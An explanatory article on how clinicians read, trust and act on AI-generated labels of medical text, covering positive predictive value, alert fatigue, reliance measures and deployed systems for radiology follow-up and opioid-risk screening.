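# How clinicians read, trust and act on language-model labels of medical text

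## What automated labels on medical text are

A text label is a category, tier or flag that a computer model assigns to a piece of medical writing, such as a nurse's note, a radiologist's report, a discharge letter or a patient's message. The label may be a single word such as "urgent". Most of this text sits in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians write notes, place orders and see alerts. No one has time to reread all of it, so hospitals use labels to bring the few passages that need attention to someone who can act on them.

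*Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (Park, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier counts in which about a fifth of radiology reports recommend further imaging, and over a third of those recommendations lead to no follow-up. Sometimes the doctor or the patient thinks the scan is unnecessary. In other cases the referring doctor misses the recommendation or loses track of it when another team takes over, or nobody tells the patient. An automated label that flags the recommendation might well help a doctor who would otherwise miss it, but it won't help a patient who can't get to the appointment.

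### From text to action

*Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes each stage of a system that the University of Wisconsin's hospital built to find inpatients who might be misusing opioids. Every 15 minutes, a program collects the notes clinicians have just filed and runs them through software that turns phrases into codes from a standard medical vocabulary, in which "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" have different codes. A neural network takes the codes from the patient's first 24 hours in hospital and returns a probability of opioid misuse. If the probability is 0.05 or higher, the EHR shows an alert when a clinician opens the patient's chart. The alert recommends consulting the addiction medicine team, and the clinician decides whether to call them.

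The 0.05 is the threshold, meaning the score or written criterion above which the clinician sees a label. People choose it based on staffing as well as statistics. In an earlier validation, the network at this setting found 87% of the patients with opioid misuse, and 76% of its alerts were correct. That works out to 26 alerts per 1,000 inpatients, which the hospital's team judged the addiction specialists could handle. A lower threshold would catch more patients but also send the specialists to more people who didn't need them.

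### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

The Wisconsin network is a trained classifier. Its developers gave it the records of patients who had already answered a drug-use questionnaire, and adjusted it until its output matched those answers. It outputs a number, so a hospital can move the threshold or rank patients by score.

Large language models (LLMs) are general-purpose models trained on text. They can label a document from written instructions, with few or no worked examples. In *GPT-4 accurately classifies the clinical actionability of emergency department imaging reports*, Tang, Reisler and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, to identify which of 1,000 imaging reports contained a finding likely to change what the emergency department did with the patient. In the prompt, which is printed in the supplement, they asked whether the report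 required a critical action and defined critical actions as admission, a change of medication, more urgent imaging, a specialist consultation or a procedure.

The list in that prompt determines which reports qualify, in place of a numerical threshold like 0.05. If someone removed specialist consultations from the list, fewer reports would presumably qualify. Park and colleagues had to make this kind of adjustment to a prompt that asked models whether a later scan was the follow-up that an earlier report had recommended. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to answer no when the later scan covered only some of the findings, so they added an instruction that covering some of them was enough.

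Prompted models can also return a written reason for a label. Park and colleagues asked for a 1 or a 0 plus an explanation of at most five sentences, with excerpts from both reports. A clinician can check such a reason against the text, unlike a bare score such as 0.07. But wrong labels come with reasons too. In one of Park and colleagues' cases, a chest CT report recommended a dedicated scan of the abdomen because of spots on the spleen, and the next report was a chest X-ray. Given both full reports, GPT-4o wrongly answered 1 and explained fluently that both were concerned with pneumonia. It answered correctly when the earlier report was cut down to its recommendation, the sentence before it and some details of the scan.

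The two kinds of model were closer on this task than one might expect. Park and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of real cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, scored 0.776 and GPT-4o scored 0.832. The two medical students who labelled the reports by hand agreed with each other at 0.846. Newer LLMs may well do better than GPT-4o, but a score much above 0.846 would be hard to interpret because the human answers are that uncertain.

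### The forms a label takes

Labels come in four common forms. The examples are invented.

- **Yes/no flag.** A report reads "8 mm lung nodule, suggest CT in 6 months", and the EHR shows "needs follow-up".
- **Severity tier.** A patient writes "my chest has felt tight since this morning", and the message gets "urgent" where others get "soon" or "routine".
- **Code or grade.** A discharge letter mentions a second operation under general anaesthetic to stop a bleed, and the model enters grade IIIb on the Clavien-Dindo scale, which surgeons use to grade complications from I (minor) to V (death).
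- **Sort order.** The message about the tight chest moves from 41st place in the inbox to 3rd. No word appears beside it.

A sort order gives the clinician nothing to dismiss, but it also pushes other messages down the list without telling anyone.

Finer labels are harder to get right and harder to check. Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, had LLMs grade 650 cases of liver surgery on the Clavien-Dindo scale. Four models that a hospital can run on its own computers matched a senior surgeon's exact grade in 75% to 78% of cases. When the models only had to separate minor complications from major ones, accuracy rose to 93% or 94%, but labeling every case "minor" would have scored 85%, because 85% of the cases had minor complications or none. A second surgeon regraded 65 of the cases, and the two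 surgeons' agreement had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So some of the models' apparent errors probably reflect disagreement among surgeons. Tang and colleagues ran into the same limit. Their two emergency physicians agreed on 89.9% of reports, and GPT-4 matched the final physician verdict on 90.4%.

### How often a positive label is correct

A clinician looking at a flag most needs to know its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive labels that are correct. PPV depends on sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags; specificity, the share of harmless cases that it does not flag; and prevalence, how common real cases are.

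Take 10,000 radiology reports of which 1% contain an error, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. There are 100 reports with an error, and the model flags 90 of them. There are 9,900 without one, and it flags 5% of those, or 495. That makes 585 flags, 90 of them correct, for a PPV of about 15%. The same steps in general form give Bayes' formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

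With prevalence fixed at 1%, the result depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100% | 95% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching every error would raise the positive predictive value (PPV) by two percentage points, while cutting false flags from 5% of clean reports to 1% would triple it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, make the same point using a specificity of 90%, at which there are about ten false alarms for each real error. The PPVs they measured on one large set of hospital reports ranged from 6% to 16%.

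A PPV from one setting can also mislead in another where prevalence differs. Tang and colleagues report a PPV of 87.5% for GPT-4 on a set of reports in which 40.8% contained an actionable finding. At the same sensitivity (88.8%) and specificity (91.5%), the PPV for a finding present in 2% of reports would be about 18%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of patients changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats that as a fair working assumption but notes that they can shift somewhat in practice.

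### How well physicians estimate these probabilities

Clinicians mostly interpret test results badly, at least when answering survey questions. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, about half of them doctors still in training. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. The median was the same for fully trained physicians and trainees.

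The clinical questions are more useful because they show where the estimates went wrong. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and a positive mammogram, the median estimate of her chance of breast cancer was 50%, against an evidence range of 3% to 9%. But respondents had put her risk before the mammogram at 5%, against an evidence range of 0.2% to 0.3%. Morgan and colleagues separated errors about the starting risk from errors about the test by calculating each respondent's likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. (In the radiology example, that factor is 90/5, or 18, which raises the odds of an error from 1:99 to 18:99.) For a urine culture, the median respondent's factor was 9, the same as in the literature. The estimates were still far too high because respondents started from a 20% chance of infection in a man whose real chance was at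 most 1%.

If this carries over to text labels, clinicians will need to know how rare the labelled finding is as well as how accurate the model is. How the numbers are presented may also matter. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey from Istanbul, cites an experiment in which 8% of estimates were right when physicians saw sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they saw likelihood ratios, and 73% when they saw a graphic. It also cites a study that found no significant difference between the two numerical formats.

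*Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* points out that experiments on base rates tend to resemble algebra word problems, which doctors don't solve when they practise medicine. This is a fair objection to most of this evidence. It applies less to Morgan and colleagues' clinical scenarios, but a questionnaire still gives no feedback, whereas a doctor who sees forty flags a week finds out fairly soon that most of them are wrong.

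### Five steps from a label to a benefit

A correct label can fail to help at any of five steps.

1. **Shown.** The label has to reach the screen of someone who can use it.
2. **Opened.** That person has to look at it. In five emergency departments, clinicians left the model's output untouched in 62.5% of flagged visits, according to *Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings* (2026).
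3. **Believed.** The clinician has to think the label is probably right.
4. **Acted on.** Someone has to order the scan or call the patient, and a clinician who believes the flag may still consider it another team's job.
5. **Of benefit to the patient.** The scan has to change something for the better.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose a model produces 100 correct flags and all of them reach the screen. Clinicians open 40, believe 36 and act on 27, and 9 patients end up better off. Raising the model's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add five or six correct flags and help about half a patient more. Getting clinicians to open 80 flags would help 18 patients instead of 9, if the later shares held. They might not, because the clinicians who now ignore the flags could also be the least inclined to act on them.

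Accuracy on a test set measures how well labels match reference answers, but none of these steps. The test set also often has far more positive cases than a hospital sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews what happens when clinicians work with AI. In its one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The difference between the two physician groups could be due to chance. The review also covers a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Neither trial tested text labels. Reading a flagged report is arguably closer to the screening task, since the reader has a narrow question to answer in both, but the Swedish readers had to read the mammograms as part of their job, while no one is required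 to open a flag.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* divides the resulting errors into commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission, where a person does nothing because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission are easy to overlook with text labels. In the radiology example, the model fails to flag 10 of the 100 errors, and a radiologist who has come to treat unflagged reports as error-free will miss all 10.

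Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts unread after too many unhelpful ones. It affects both interruptive alerts, which clinicians must acknowledge before continuing their work, and passive ones, such as an icon beside a name, which they can ignore. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and found that "fatigue" took several forms. Some doctors had stopped noticing alerts. Others recognized an alert by its title or colour and closed it, or remembered that it had been irrelevant the day before and assumed it still was.

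This habit is partly reasonable. At a PPV of 15%, a radiologist who dismisses every flag unread is right about 85% of the time, but misses the 90 real errors among the 585 flags. Override rates for some drug alerts exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override rate doesn't measure how many dismissals were mistakes, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have had a good reason to dismiss it.

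### Measuring reliance

Detecting automation bias takes a finer measure than an override rate. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, and the two can come apart: a person may follow a bank adviser they don't trust, because the advice still looks like the best option. Their method has people answer first, see the model's answer, and then answer again. It yields two numbers:

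- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** among cases where the person was first wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** among cases where the person was first right and the model wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a physician sorts 200 reports into "needs follow-up" and "doesn't", and disagrees with the model on 40 (these numbers are also invented).

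| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, model right (30 reports) | 24 | 6 |
| Physician first right, model wrong (10 reports) | 4 | 6 |

RAIR is 24/30, or 80%, and RSR is 4/10, or 40%. The other 160 reports don't count, because when the physician and model agree from the start, we can't tell whether the physician relied on the model.

Now suppose that both were right on 150 of those 160. The physician alone scores 160 out of 200 (80%), the model alone 180 (90%), and the physician with the model 178 (89%). The physician improves by nine points with the model, but gives up a correct answer in 6 of the 10 cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong. The pair also does slightly worse than the model alone, so Schemmer and colleagues would not call this appropriate reliance, a term they reserve for pairs that beat both the person and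 the model.

A physician who always deferred to the model would have an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, would expect roughly that pattern from automation bias, but the 46 physicians they tested scored about 64% on both measures. However, RSR is based on fewer cases as the model improves, and both measures require a first answer given before the label appears. Experiments collect that answer, but hospitals almost never do, so the logs of a working alert system can show how often clinicians went along with a label but not how often it changed their minds.

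## Flags on radiology reports: false alarms and unopened prompts

Hospitals want labels on radiology reports mainly to catch mistakes in the report, such as "left" where the radiologist meant "right", and to catch findings that need another scan or a visit which nobody has arranged. Most of the flags that software raises for mistakes are false. Flags for missing follow-up are usually right, but clinicians leave many of them unopened, and there is little evidence on what happens to the patients afterwards.

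### Proofreading reports for errors

In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports that physicians had deemed free of errors. It found 96 real errors, but only 5% of its flags were correct. In an earlier test on a smaller set of reports with deliberately added errors, GPT-4 caught 89% of the factual errors, while human readers caught between 33% and 69%. GPT-4 took 16 seconds per report, compared with 82 to 121 seconds for the readers. A model can therefore be better than people at finding errors and still raise mostly false alarms, because real errors are so rare.

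Many test sets hide the problem of false alarms because so many of their reports contain errors. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) is typical. Its dataset included 1,656 synthetic chest reports, 828 of which contained errors. A program that flagged these reports at random would have a PPV of 50%.

Kim and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the head CT study, then tried to reduce the false flags. Their 2026 study, whose PPVs appeared earlier, used 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, with 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They planted no errors in the reports. The software is given only the text, not the images, so it can find only mistakes that show up in the wording, such as a lesion that changes sides between the findings and the impression (the radiologist's conclusion).

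The simplest version gave the whole report to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it in one prompt to find errors and rule out false positives. Some of the false flags came from text around the report itself. One header gave the date of an earlier scan as 10/20, while the body mentioned a scan from October 5th. The radiologist had compared the new scan with both earlier scans, but o3 flagged the dates as a contradiction.

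In the second version, a much cheaper model (GPT-4.1-nano) first cut the report down to its findings and impression, and o3 then did the same job on what was left. This removed the header mistakes, but o3 still read sentences too literally. For example, it flagged a conflict in a report that described no masses in the low pelvis and then metastases in the pelvic bones, although the first statement was about the pelvic cavity.

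The third version kept the same first step and split o3's work into two prompts. In the first prompt, o3 listed candidate errors, and in the second, it re-examined them in the context of the full report. The table below shows the results per 1,000 reports, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Version | Real errors flagged | False flags | PPV | Flags to read per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
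| Whole report, one prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | 16 |
| Shortened report, one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | 13 |
| Shortened report, two prompts | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | 6 |

Kim and colleagues report that reviewers had 192 flagged reports to check before and 88 after (the table's counts give 191 for the first figure). At one minute per flag, review time falls from a little over three hours to about an hour and a half. They value a radiologist's minute at $4.74, so the third version saves about $500 per 1,000 reports, of which only $4 comes from cheaper computing.

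The saving is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because the flags that remain are harder to judge. Radiologists classified 30 of the final version's false flags. In 16 the model had flagged acceptable wording, and in 13 it had reported a discrepancy without enough support. Both kinds presumably take longer to dismiss than a mismatched date.

It is less clear where the improvement came from. Among 30 false flags from the simplest version, only 7 were mechanical mistakes about headers, sections or abbreviations. At that rate, about 42 of the 179 false flags would be mechanical, but 105 disappeared, so the final version must also have dropped many flags about meaning. The paper reports that 88 candidates went through the second prompt's check, which is also the number of flags left at the end. If both figures are right, the check removed nothing and the improvement came from the new detection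 prompt. But the number of candidates may be a slip, in which case the second prompt is the obvious explanation.

With only 14 real errors, the 95% confidence interval for the final PPV runs from 9% to 25%. When the team replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, the PPV fell back to 8.1%, so a hospital that changes its model would need to measure the PPV again. The reviewers read only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three versions missed.

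### Why the same kind of tool can look much better elsewhere

*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports as they stood before final review. The model flagged 207 reports, and two senior radiologists judged 117 of the flags correct, a positive predictive value of 56.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 raised false flags more often than o3. It raised 90 on the 683 reports without a confirmed error (13%), while the best version in the MIMIC-III study did so on 74 of 986 (7.5%). But a larger share of DeepSeek-R1's flags were correct, because at least 14.6% of the emergency reports contained an error, about ten times the rate that Kim and colleagues found. The studies also defined errors differently. Shen and colleagues counted spelling mistakes as real errors, while Kim and colleagues counted flags for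 typographical errors as false positives.

This suggests that running the proofreader on drafts, before a senior colleague has removed most of the errors, would be an easy way to improve its PPV. Kim and colleagues similarly want the software to check each report after dictation and show its flags, with reasons, before the radiologist signs. But they think the current version would raise too many alerts for a busy department.

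Some false flags are still useful. Shen and colleagues judged 17 of their 90 false flags potentially beneficial, for instance because the model had flagged a compressed nerve root that appeared in the findings but not in the impression. In the head CT study, 14% of the false positives were potentially beneficial. Radiologists might well tolerate a model whose false flags sometimes improve the report, but neither study observed radiologists using one in their daily work.

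Missed errors also matter because radiologists may come to trust unflagged reports. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four copies of each of 256 reports and planted one error in each copy. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. GPT-4.1 was best at detecting inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent scan after a normal X-ray, and worst at detecting physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. In MRI reports, it detected only a third of the physical impossibilities and missed about half of the anatomical errors, which could lead to surgery on the wrong side.

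These results come from older models given a bare prompt and no examples, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The test also included no error-free reports, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### Incidental findings in five emergency departments

A CT scan for a suspected kidney stone may also show a nodule in the lung. Doctors call this an incidental finding, and call it actionable if someone should follow it up. Emergency clinicians don't consistently tell patients about such findings or record that they did. One reason may be that patients go home or to another ward within hours, and the nodule is unrelated to why they came.

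*Real-World Accuracy and Clinician Usage of Artificial Intelligence–Flagged Actionable Incidental Findings*, an abstract from a May 2026 emergency medicine conference, describes a study in five emergency departments from July 10 to September 28, 2025. GPT-4o read the text of radiology reports and picked out actionable incidental findings and the recommended follow-up. The EHR showed this output to clinicians when they discharged the patient or handed the patient over to an inpatient team. Clinicians could mark the output as accurate or "discordant" and record that they had told the patient. Responding was optional, and clinicians ignored the output in most visits.

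| Stage | Visits | Share of flagged visits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flagged at least one finding | 4,972 | 100% |
| A clinician reviewed the output | 1,864 | 37.5% |
| The clinician marked it accurate | 1,850 | 37.2% |
| The clinician documented disclosure | 1,655 | 33.3% |

(The abstract gives 3,018 unreviewed visits, but 4,972 minus 1,864 is 3,108, which also fits its figure of 62.5%. Someone probably swapped two digits.)

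Overall, clinicians documented about one disclosure for every three flagged visits, and nearly all of the loss occurred at the second row. The problem was low uptake, the share of displayed labels that clinicians open, answer or act on. Clinicians disputed only 14 outputs. If GPT-4o had produced acceptable outputs in all 14 cases, they might have documented 12 or 13 more disclosures. If they had instead reviewed half of the flagged visits and handled the additional ones as they handled those they did review, they would have documented about 550 more.

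The abstract gives no reason why clinicians left so many prompts unopened. False alarms from this tool are an unlikely cause, because clinicians who looked at the output rarely disagreed with it. Volume doesn't seem to explain it either, since 61 flagged visits a day across five departments is about 12 per department. Perhaps some clinicians had already read the radiology report and told the patient. Others may have been too busy at handoff, or may have learned from other alerts to close anything optional. These explanations call for different remedies, and none is needed where the clinician had already told the patient.

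### What 99% accuracy means here

Clinicians marked 99.25% of the outputs they reviewed as accurate. The researchers checked the 14 disputed outputs by hand and found that 11 were technically accurate, which leaves three confirmed mistakes. Clinicians may have rejected some of the 11 because an accurate flag can still be useless, for example if the patient's oncologist has been watching a nodule for years, but this is a guess.

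The PPV was 99% here and 16% for the proofreader, but the tasks are very different. For an incidental finding, the radiologist has already seen the nodule and often written down what to do about it, so the model only has to find the right sentence. Such findings are also far more common than errors in finished reports.

Clinicians saw only what GPT-4o had flagged, so their ratings don't measure how many findings it missed. If the model had overlooked another 1,000 visits with an actionable finding, every number in the table would be the same. To measure misses, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged reports.

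The other limit is that a clinician can mark an output as accurate without checking it. Of the 1,655 disclosures, clinicians copied the model's text verbatim into 1,392 (84.1%) and edited it in the other 263. Copying may be efficient, since there is no point in retyping text that correctly states that the patient has a 6 mm nodule and needs a CT in a year. But a clinician who copied the text without reading the radiology report would leave the same record.

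The EHR could help to separate the two if it logged whether the clinician opened the radiology report before copying. A simulation could go further by including a few outputs with known mistakes. In the real deployment, clinicians disputed all three confirmed mistakes, which is mildly reassuring. But the abstract gives no results from an independent check of the 1,850 outputs they accepted, so we don't know how many of those contained mistakes.

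The effect of the flags is also hard to judge because the study had no comparison group, and clinicians would have documented some of the 1,655 disclosures without any prompt. A documented disclosure also doesn't show that the patient completed a follow-up scan, and the researchers say they still have to study follow-up completion.

### Parkland's outreach queue

Parkland Health in Dallas sends its flags to staff who contact patients, so it doesn't rely on a busy clinician to open them. Since 2018, its radiologists have been able to insert a template phrase, or "macro", into a report that recommends follow-up imaging. The EHR detects the macro and puts the report into a queue for patient outreach. But radiologists often write a recommendation without inserting the macro, and then the report never reaches the queue.

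Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes software that Alex Treacher and colleagues at Parkland built to close this gap. They published the work in NEJM Catalyst in February 2026. They used Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and refined its prompt on 1,000 imaging orders without retraining the model. The software labels each report by whether the radiologist recommended follow-up imaging. It also extracts the type of scan, the timing and the reason, with 94% accuracy.

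On a random sample of 10,000 reports, the model correctly flagged 513, while the macros had caught 83. The model's overall accuracy was 98.7%, so at most 130 labels were wrong. Even if all of these were false flags, its PPV would still be about 80% (513 of 643), far higher than that of any of the proofreaders.

The team then ran the model for three months on more than 120,000 studies in "silent mode", where it labeled reports in real time but had no effect on care. The model flagged 9,600 studies, or 8%, and the macros flagged 1,145. In the sample of 10,000, the model flagged at most 6.4%, so either the mix of scans was different or false flags were more common in live use.

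Because the model ran silently, we can't yet tell how its flags affect patients. Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* attributes an increase in scheduled scans to the model. That is hard to reconcile with silent mode, and according to Morton, the researchers want further work on whether the flags lead to completed imaging or better diagnoses. The evidence so far is that the model finds many recommendations that the macros miss.

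Acting on the flags would take a lot of staff. The macros sent about 13 reports a day to the queue during the silent trial, and the model would have sent about 105. Many of these patients would have had their scan without a phone call. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* cites adherence rates for recommended imaging of between 29% and 77%. If Parkland fell in that range and every flag were correct, about 2,200 to 6,800 of the 9,600 patients would have missed the scan. The outreach team would do better to call those patients first, but the label doesn't identify them.

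### Who should receive the flag?

The referring clinician is the natural recipient because, as Park and colleagues note, referrers are usually responsible for making sure the patient hears about the recommendation and follows it. The clinician also knows things the report may leave out, such as whether the patient has already had the scan elsewhere or is too ill to benefit from it. A clinician at the bedside can tell the patient immediately, whereas an outreach worker has to track the patient down by phone.

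Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system around Chicago, began sending flags to ordering physicians on a large scale in December 2020. Its software predates today's LLMs. Nurses and other staff on light duty had marked the relevant passages in reports to train it. Northwestern Medicine's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Solve One of Health Care’s Most Enduring Problems* (2022) describes the training material as "huge amounts of data", which presumably means thousands of reports.

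Within three minutes of a radiologist signing a report, the software scans it for follow-up recommendations and alerts the ordering physician. The alert shows the report text and a link for ordering the suggested scan, and a physician who doesn't want the scan can select a reason and close it. If nobody acts, the system sends another alert. The patient gets a letter after seven days, and follow-up nurses take over when a patient has no Northwestern physician or doesn't use the online portal.

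An earlier article in Radiology Business gives the results for the first 13 months. The software screened more than 570,000 imaging studies and flagged 5% of them, or about 28,500, for lung findings, with a PPV of 90%. Physicians interacted with the alerts nearly 5,000 times, roughly once for every six flags, and the system tracked more than 2,400 follow-ups to completion. The follow-up count understates the eventual total, because a radiologist may recommend a scan six or twelve months ahead, and some of those dates fell after the study ended. The interaction rate is harder to excuse, and it is lower than the 37.5% in the five emergency departments, although the two systems counted different things.

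A follow-up team has the opposite strengths. Opening the flag is its job, so a flag is much less likely to sit unread.

A false flag probably also does less damage when it goes to a team, since it takes a nurse a few minutes but doesn't add to a physician's alert fatigue. A hospital could therefore accept a lower PPV for these flags, as long as it has enough staff to work through them.

The evidence that such teams help patients comes mostly from programs without a comparison group. Kusterbeck describes an emergency department where radiologists fill in a form for each incidental finding, which goes by email to a nurse navigator who coordinates the follow-up. Between July 2021 and May 2022 they submitted 1,207 reports, and the program detected ten new cancers, or about one for every 120 reports. No model was involved, but the nurse's work would be much the same if a model had written the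 flags.

AuntMinnie's *AI-based program helps follow up incidental lung nodules on CT* describes a program in which navigators use AI software to track patients with lung nodules. Staff aimed for 75% follow-up "closure" and reported a rate close to 99%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team can close a case without the patient having a scan.

A hospital can also give clinicians time to act, then have the team follow up only with patients who still need it. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence as a safety net for incidentally identified lung nodules*, a commercial tool flagged CT reports that mentioned a lung nodule, and a nodule expert reviewed each flagged report two weeks after the scan to see whether the patient was getting appropriate care. By then, a clinician who intended to act has usually had time to order the next scan or make a referral, so the expert can focus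 on patients whose nodules nobody has dealt with. Parkland's label does not show whether anyone has already acted.

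## An opioid-risk alert drawn from hospital notes

The University of Wisconsin's opioid screener shows an alert every time a clinician opens a flagged patient's chart, so it is harder to avoid than the prompts about incidental findings, which emergency clinicians could leave unopened. Between March and October 2023, clinicians dismissed nearly nine in ten of these alerts, but they used the alert to order an addiction consult in about a fifth of the flagged hospital stays. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* also reports 47% lower odds of readmission, though that figure comes mostly from patients whose consults had not come through the alert.

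### An older kind of text classifier

The screener is a convolutional neural network, a kind of classifier that predates LLMs, so it can't write a reason for its label. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues developed it on notes from 54,915 hospital stays at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago (*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm*, 2022).

The network takes medical codes as input, and the Wisconsin team left out the software module that detects negation, so "denies heroin use" presumably produces the same code as "heroin use". Even so, about three-quarters of the network's positive labels in the Chicago validation were correct.

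*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of a man who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. The triage nurse's note listed "heroin overdose" among his past conditions, between a broken finger and a knee complaint, where a busy surgical team could easily miss it. The network gave the note a probability of 0.68, far above the alert threshold of 0.05.

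The hospital's analysts could see which codes had raised a score and used this to monitor the model. The clinician saw a message that the patient was at high risk for opioid misuse.

An LLM might well label these notes more accurately, and could quote the line about the overdose. But a hospital using one would still have to decide who sees the alert, how often it returns and what happens when someone closes it. The Wisconsin alert data are useful for those decisions whatever model produces the label.

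### Fewer flags than expected

The network rescored each patient as new notes arrived. The team expected 26 alerts per 1,000 inpatients, which would have meant about 460 flagged stays among the roughly 17,600 in the eight-month study. The screener flagged 157, or about 9 per 1,000.

The preprint doesn't explain the gap. Opioid misuse may be less common among inpatients in Madison than in Chicago, and the team had changed the alert to leave out certain patients. Some patients may also have had a consult order before the alert could appear.

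It isn't clear how many of the 157 flags were correct. Before launch, a physician reviewed 100 stays from 2021 and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92% (Afshar and colleagues, 2023). The team had deliberately included extra patients with diagnosis codes for substance use, who are harder to classify. If 3% of inpatients misused opioids, a specificity of 92% across the whole hospital would produce about 78 false flags per 1,000 inpatients, and only about a quarter of all flags would be correct. The false-flag rate among ordinary inpatients must have been much lower than 8%, since the alert flagged far fewer patients than that.

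### Interviews, two redesigns and a survey of six people

The team interviewed three nurse practitioners, a family medicine resident and a surgeon before launch. In response, it wrote an educational flyer, added detail to the alert, gave clinicians ways to decline the consult, and changed when and where the alert appeared.

The team then redesigned the alert twice between December 2022 and February 2023. In the first round, it added emergency department notes to the network's input so that the alert could appear earlier. In the second, it preselected an order for the Clinical Opiate Withdrawal Scale, a checklist of withdrawal symptoms, so that clinicians could order the checklist and the consult together. Over four weeks, the number of stays in which clinicians ordered both at once rose significantly.

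The team then surveyed clinicians who had interacted with the alert. All six respondents found it helpful and said it didn't disrupt their work. This is very little evidence for a hospital-wide alert, and clinicians who habitually close alerts were probably the least likely to answer.

### What clinicians did with 4,328 alerts

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged hospital stays | 157 |
| Alerts shown | 4,328 |
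| Alerts dismissed | 3,789 |
| Dismissed without a documented reason | 3,434 |
| Stays with a consult ordered through the alert | 34 |

(The preprint gives 3,789 as the number dismissed without a reason, but its percentages only work if that is the total number of dismissals. The 3,434 is 90.6% of it.)

The median flagged stay had 10 alerts and the mean was about 28, so a few patients must have triggered very many. The alert appeared to any inpatient provider who opened the chart and kept reappearing until someone acted.

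This makes the dismissal rate a poor measure of whether the alert worked. Suppose ten clinicians open a patient's chart. Nine close the alert because they belong to another team or are only checking a blood result, and the tenth orders the consult. The dismissal rate is 90%, but the patient gets the consult the alert recommended. In Wisconsin, fewer than 1% of alerts led to a consult order, but 22% of flagged stays did.

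A clinician might also close the alert and order the consult from the usual order screen, which would count as a dismissal. Or the patient may have refused to see the addiction team.

Clinicians gave a reason for only 355 dismissals. They called the alert inappropriate in 102 cases, deferred the decision in 98, canceled the consult order in 97, weren't on the patient's primary team in 38 and gave other reasons in 20. Afshar and colleagues conclude that most reasons had nothing to do with the model's accuracy. That is true of the 355, although "inappropriate" was the most common reason. These reasons are a weak basis for judging the other 3,434 dismissals, because a clinician who closes an alert without reading it has no view on its accuracy.

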